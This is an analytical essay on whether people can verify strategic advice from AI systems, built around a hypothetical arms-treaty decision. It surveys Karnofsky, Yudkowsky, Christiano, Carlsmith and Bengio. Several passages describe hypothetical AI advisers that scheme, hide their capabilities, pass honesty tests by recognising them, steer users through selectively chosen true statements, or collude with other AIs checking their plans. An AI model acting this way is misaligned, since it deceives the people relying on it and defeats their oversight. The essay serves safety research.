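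Accurate information may not help much either, because nobody sees what would have happened without the treaty. Suppose the risk of war is 1% a year without it and 0.5% with it. The chance of fifteen years of peace is then 86% without the treaty and 93% with it. If the government signs and fifteen years of peace follow, the odds that the treaty halved the risk rather than left it unchanged rise by a factor of only about 1.08, which is lower than the 1.14 that even the outmatched checker's test provided in the earlier model.

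Advice about a rival is also hard to check because the rival reacts to what the government does with it. If an AI system predicts that the rival will cheat on an arms treaty, the government may refuse to sign it and build more missiles. The rival will probably build more too, and the prediction will look correct even if the refusal caused the build-up. Testing the rival beforehand is unreliable, because a rival who knows about the test can behave well until it ends.

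People had trouble judging this kind of advice long before machines gave it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did worse than simple extrapolations of past trends, although some were consistently better than others. Governments had kept consulting such experts without knowing which ones were good. A machine can be far better than any person at chess or factorisation and still give advice that people can check. But people can't reliably tell good advisers on strategy from bad ones even when the advisers are human, so the verification threshold there may be at or below the level of a human expert.

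### Checkable and uncheckable claims in the treaty advice

Officials can still check much of what the system tells them:

| Claim | How officials could check it | How far that gets them |
|---|---|---|
| "The rival has about 450 missiles" | Count launch sites in satellite images | Most of the way, except for hidden missiles |
| "Either side can withdraw at six months' notice" | Have lawyers read the treaty | All the way |
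| "If the rival hides extra missiles at six declared sites, a year of inspections has a 75% chance of reaching at least one of those sites" | Redo the calculation | All the way |
| "There is an 80% chance that the rival will keep to the limit" | Study its past conduct, ask other forecasters, score the system's short-term forecasts | Part of the way |
| "Other countries won't build more missiles in response" | The same | Part of the way |
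| "The treaty is worth the risk" | Discuss it | No test exists |

The calculation about inspections takes a few minutes. If inspectors choose 12 of the 60 sites at random, 48 escape inspection. The chance that all six guilty sites are among those 48 is

48/60 × 47/59 × 46/58 × 45/57 × 44/56 × 43/55 ≈ 0.25

which leaves a 75% chance of reaching at least one. After two years of independent random choices, that chance rises to 94%. But the calculation assumes that the rival would hide missiles at sites it has declared. A sensible cheat would use a warehouse that isn't on the list, so this correct calculation is useful only if a forecast of the rival's conduct is right.

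Officials can score the system's forecasts for the next few months, but the treaty depends on what the rival does over fifteen years, perhaps under a different leader.

Even a perfect forecast would leave the recommendation open. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps to the treaty. Let B be how much better off the country would be if it did, and H how much worse off if it cheated, both compared with having no treaty. By the same comparison of accepting with refusing as in the earlier model, the treaty is worth accepting if

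p > H / (B + H)

Suppose everyone accepts the system's estimate that the other side is 80% likely to comply with the treaty. One minister thinks being cheated would do three times as much harm as an honest treaty would do good, so she needs a probability above 75% and accepts the treaty. Her colleague thinks it would do five times as much harm, so he needs more than 83% and refuses. They can agree on every fact, clause and forecast and still disagree about the treaty.

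The ratio H/B depends on value judgments that can't be settled with satellite images. Someone has to decide how to weigh a small reduction in the risk of a war that would kill millions against a larger risk of losing a border dispute, and whether deaths in the rival country count as much as deaths at home. The system's recommendation to accept implies that the ratio is below 4, even if the system doesn't state this.

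Ministers could ask the system to state its ratio and then supply their own. That would help, but a real decision has dozens of such weights, and somebody has to choose which considerations to include. For example, the system might not mention that the limit also covers missiles the country keeps as a defence against a third state. Officials can confirm every claim the system makes without noticing the omission. Even if they verify 95 claims out of 100, they have not verified the conclusion if it depends on the other five.

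### Accepting moral claims on somebody else's word

Suppose the system goes further and tells the ministers that they should count deaths in the rival country as much as deaths in their own. Philosophers call accepting a moral claim on someone else's word "moral deference", and they disagree about whether people should do it.

It seems normal to rely on a friend for the weather forecast, but strange to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so, even if the friend is right. Alison Hills suggests a reason in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). Someone who defers on a moral question may gain a true belief without understanding why it is true, so she can't explain it or work out what to do in a similar case. A minister who deferred to the system would have the same problem when parliament asked for her reasons.

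In "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014), David Enoch imagines someone who has repeatedly supported wars at the start and later concluded that they were unjustified, while a friend judged them correctly from the beginning. Enoch thinks this person should defer to the friend about the next war, because other people's lives are at risk and it would be wrong to gamble with them for the sake of reaching one's own conclusion. His argument applies well to ministers, whose decisions affect millions of people who have no interest in how well the ministers understand ethics.

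But the ministers would first have to know that the system is more reliable than they are. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that people can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but have no such independent way to test a moral expert. The person in Enoch's example judges the friend's record by his own later opinions. This may be reasonable if the friend didn't influence those opinions. An AI system that had discussed policy with him every day might have shaped them, and his later agreement would then be weak evidence that the system was right.

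For example, a minister might at first judge the harm of being cheated to be five times the benefit of the treaty. After a month of conversations with the system, she judges it to be only three times the benefit and supports the treaty. She may have learned something, or the system may just have been persuasive, as AI systems already are in experiments. Asking her won't show which, because she would find her new view more convincing either way. The government could record ministers' views beforehand and keep a few ministers away from the system for comparison. This would show how much the conversations had changed ministers' views, but not whether the new views were better.

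### Wei Dai's argument about philosophical progress

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has made a more general form of this argument. It concerns metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what would count as progress in it. In outline:

1. People understand fairly well how science makes progress, but not how philosophy does.
2. The methods people use in the two don't look much alike, so AI techniques that work for science may not work for philosophy.
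3. Developers may train AI systems to be persuasive, and people don't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments.
4. A society can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but it might make a philosophical mistake permanent, for instance by using AI to lock in its current values.

Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag behind their ability in coding, maths and science. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives one reason to expect a lag, which is that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by something objective, such as revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only with their own possibly faulty judgement. The same applies to advice.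 A government can find out within months whether a system counts missiles accurately, so developers can improve that skill much faster than the system's judgement of what a war would cost.

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the essay under discussion, is somewhat more hopeful. He counts philosophy as conceptual research, the kind he considers hardest to evaluate, but he notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. This agreement gives developers something to train on. He also notes that AI systems were already decent at philosophy in 2025.

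It may be agreement within one school, though. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* writes that ChatGPT is analytic by default, and that friends in the continental tradition, which has different standards, dislike this. The commenter could imagine feeling the same distaste for a system that did better philosophy than any living person. People in that position would reject the better work, so their reactions wouldn't show whether the system had improved.

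Wei Dai also suggests looking for approaches to AI safety that give acceptable results whichever side of a philosophical dispute is right. Some treaties would meet that standard. At an 80% chance of compliance, the treaty is worth accepting only for people whose ratio H/B is below 4. Better inspections might raise that chance to 95%, which would make the treaty worth accepting for anyone with a ratio below 19. The ministers would still disagree about values, but fewer of their disagreements would affect the decision.

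### Tools that only make suggestions

Hopes of avoiding these difficulties by keeping AI in an advisory role go back well before modern chatbots. Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), explained why his charity evaluator, GiveWell, did not recommend donating to the organisation that later became MIRI. One objection was that the institute assumed advanced AI would act as an agent. He compared two sets of instructions:

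- An agent calculates which action would best achieve some measure, then carries it out.
- A tool makes the same calculation, then summarises it for the user, including the likely intermediate effects and other options that score well.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a system to trick anyone, because it has no goal of getting the user to follow the route.

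In the same post, he doubts how much human checking can achieve. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the institute's formal argument that its AI is safe, he would put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. A tool avoids this problem when people can try out its suggestions, as drivers can with routes, but the treaty would be harder to test beforehand.

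Yudkowsky answered the same year, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, that "summarise it for the user" hides most of the difficulty. If someone asks why a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a system claims that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people can't check for themselves whether the protein will fold as the system predicts. After users have had to take a dozen such answers on faith, the designers might require the system to choose plans that users can understand, but the system would then be selecting what to tell people according to its effect on them.

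He adapts an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the disease is incurable and death is certain. It has predicted that the patient will then commit suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. The system's only action is to display a report, which may be true.

The protein is the weaker example, because a laboratory could make the protein and examine its shape, which takes time but doesn't require trusting the system. The disease example is harder to answer because it shows that an adviser can do harm by choosing which true statements to make, if its designers have made it aim at an outcome and not just at informing the user. Karnofsky's tool by definition has no such aim, so the disagreement is partly about whether engineers could build a highly capable system that fits the definition.

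By 2016 Karnofsky was less confident that they could. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he writes that reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding results, may make agents much easier to build than tools. He also found it much harder to see how modern AI systems reach their answers than he had expected in 2012. He still thought tools had some potential.

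### Whether the most important plans are checkable

Yudkowsky made a broader claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). It concerns "pivotal acts", actions large enough to stop any later AI project from destroying the world. He argues that no output of an AI system could both make such an act possible and be something people can check first:

1. A system smarter than people considers options that they don't, so they can't foresee everything it might do.
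2. Its outputs affect the world through processes that people only partly understand.
3. If people can't already perform the act themselves, the plan must use facts they don't know, at the least the fact that this sequence of actions works.
4. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.

He adds that people can fully predict the effects of a system's plans only if the system is much weaker than they are in the relevant field. Nobody could guarantee such a prediction even for the plans of an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

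People who can't foresee everything a plan will do may still be able to check it, as the chess novice can confirm a checkmate. The treaty fits Yudkowsky's description better. Its value depends on how other governments, with their own advisers, will respond over fifteen years, and a good reason to sign might be one no official has thought of.

Paul Christiano replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in practice checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also rejects the idea that one act has to save the world. Aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and using up opportunities that a dangerous system might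 exploit. People would need to check many modest contributions, each with its own evidence, and could correct some mistakes along the way.

Christiano also expects AI systems to generate useful ideas and find problems with them well before the systems are catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky worries that a system might conceal what it can do until it is ready to act. Christiano answers that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and that this training would weed out systems that hold back. He therefore expects people to see slightly weaker versions of a dangerous ability first, and to get help from the systems that have them.

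Christiano says he states most of these disagreements without arguing for them, and his evidence about verification comes from research and development. Treaties have few of the features that make research easy to check. He concedes something similar when he writes that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions about AI, because experience won't correct them in time. His point about smaller steps applies better to treaties. The two countries could begin with a one-year freeze at a few bases and learn something from it, though a patient rival could also honour the freeze so that it can cheat later.

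### Evaluating the adviser

When people can't check advice, they can still look into the adviser. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation. An example is judging a string theory textbook by its authors' reputations and its peer review. Output-focused evaluation would mean reading the textbook and trying to follow its claims.

In practice people mix them. A detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts this suspect could invent so many consistent details. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. So the ministers get less and less evidence from reading the treaty advice as the system gets better at making a case for anything.

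Carlsmith's main form of process-focused evaluation is to study how a system's behaviour carries over from questions people can judge to questions they can't. For example, if people can judge answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train the system on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2. Success would be some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. The government could do the same with forecasts about the rival over one month, one year and fifteen years.

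He also suggests testing systems on events after their training data ends, or on simulated civilisations in which researchers could try out different policies. Researchers could run a simulation with and without the treaty to supply the missing alternatives. This would help only to the extent that the simulated rival behaved like the real one.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends a closely related approach for long-range forecasting and policy decisions. Developers would supervise the steps a system takes to reach an answer, partly to keep it from gaming the measure of success they would otherwise reward. For the treaty, officials could then examine the system's reasoning, provided that the steps it showed them were the ones it really used.

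All of this gets harder if the system might be scheming, which means deliberately misleading people to gain power. Carlsmith acknowledges that a schemer could behave well at levels 1 and 2 because people can judge its answers there. Yudkowsky goes further in MIRI's list, arguing that nobody can learn from behaviour alone what a strategically aware system wants to hide.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why running more tests may add little. People can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. These tests often share assumptions and methods, so their results can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that its adviser is honest. An honest adviser passes any given test 90% of the time and a dishonest one 50%. The last column of this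 table assumes that a fifth of dishonest advisers can recognise tests and pass 90% of the time, while the rest pass 40% of the time, so the average for dishonest advisers is still 50%.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Chance of honesty if results are unrelated | Chance of honesty if some dishonest advisers recognise tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 83% |

In the last column, no number of tests of this kind can raise the chance above about 83%. The government would need a different kind of evidence, perhaps from inside the model.

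### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed building an adviser that has no ends of its own. He and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by combining the predictions of those theories:

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

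For example, suppose the system gives a 70% chance that the rival wants security and a 30% chance that it wants territory. The rival would keep the treaty with a probability of 90% if it wants security and 30% if it wants territory. The overall chance that it keeps the treaty is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%. If the data instead supported an 80% chance that the rival wants security, the overall chance would be 78%. The minister who needs more than 75% would refuse at 72% and accept at 78%.

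The system would treat what people say as data to explain. If a rival's diplomat promised to comply, the system would treat it as a fact that the promise was made, but not that the rival will comply. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

This is in some ways a modern version of Karnofsky's tool, with an account of how engineers might build it. Their 2025 paper is a research plan, so people would still need evidence that training had produced a system like the one described. People could also turn a pure predictor into a planner by accident. If officials asked it to score 100,000 draft treaties and signed the one with the best predicted result, they might well choose a draft that the predictor was badly wrong about. And since the system only gives probabilities, ministers would still have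 to decide how to weigh harm against benefit.

### Restricting the advice or trusting the adviser

A government that can't check the whole recommendation has two options besides ignoring the system.

A government can choose to act only on what it can check. Officials would use the system to count missiles, calculate inspection rates and find loopholes in the treaty text, and ministers would weigh the findings themselves. They could also ask for proposals that are easier to check, such as a treaty with shorter stages and more inspections. This keeps people in charge of the decision without assuming anything about the system's aims. But officials would have to choose many of the questions themselves, because a system can still steer the decision by selecting which true facts to report.

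If ministers are restricted to advice they can check, they lose whatever benefit the other advice would have brought. If the system really is a better strategist than they are, they may turn down a treaty that would have prevented a war. They would also face strong pressure to drop the restriction if the rival acted on everything its own system recommended and seemed to be doing well. Nobody could be sure that the rival's success came from the advice, but ministers would find it hard to wait fifteen years to find out.

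The government can instead trust the adviser, but it would then need evidence that the adviser is competent, honest and not pursuing other goals. The adviser's scored forecasts can partly show its competence. Officials could test its honesty with questions whose answers they secretly know, especially where the truth is unwelcome. A system with other goals might favour the treaty because the government would then depend on it to monitor compliance for fifteen years. Such a system could answer every test question truthfully and mislead the ministers only about the treaty.

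Asking other AI systems for a second opinion would help less if they had goals of their own. Yudkowsky warns that a sufficiently advanced system checking another's plan might approve it in exchange for a share of the gains. He does not expect human-level systems to do this.

Evidence that an adviser isn't pursuing other goals is evidence that it is aligned. Keeping humans in charge was attractive because it seemed to make this evidence unnecessary. If people could catch bad advice, the adviser's goals wouldn't matter much. Once they can't catch it, they have to solve the alignment problem for the adviser, or at least enough of it to justify relying on its advice. It makes no difference that the ministers sign the treaty themselves if they sign whatever the system recommends.

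Relying on an AI adviser might still require much less trust than relying on an autonomous AI system. An agent that ran a country's defence would need good values or reliable obedience to act well in unforeseen situations. An honest adviser only has to report what it expects to happen and how sure it is, and doesn't need to know whether peace is worth the risk of being cheated. Developers can train and test honesty on millions of questions with known answers, and an adviser with no access to weapons or money has fewer ways to do harm when it fails. Officials can also ask the same question of a fresh copy that has no record of the first conversation, and take as long as they like to consider the reply.

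This is a strong argument for relying on advice about facts and forecasts. Honesty is still hard to establish, because training a system on questions people can answer may teach it to tell them what they would believe, as in the guarded diamond example. But building a system that reports its forecasts honestly is a narrower goal than building one that can safely be given power, and Bengio's proposal is an attempt at the narrower goal.

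The argument gives less support to relying on the final recommendation. An honest adviser could tell the ministers that the rival has an 80% chance of complying, which inspections would help, what a war would probably do, and which considerations had changed other people's minds. If they asked whether being cheated would be three or five times as bad as an honest treaty would be good, it could give its honest opinion, but they would still need a reason to adopt it.
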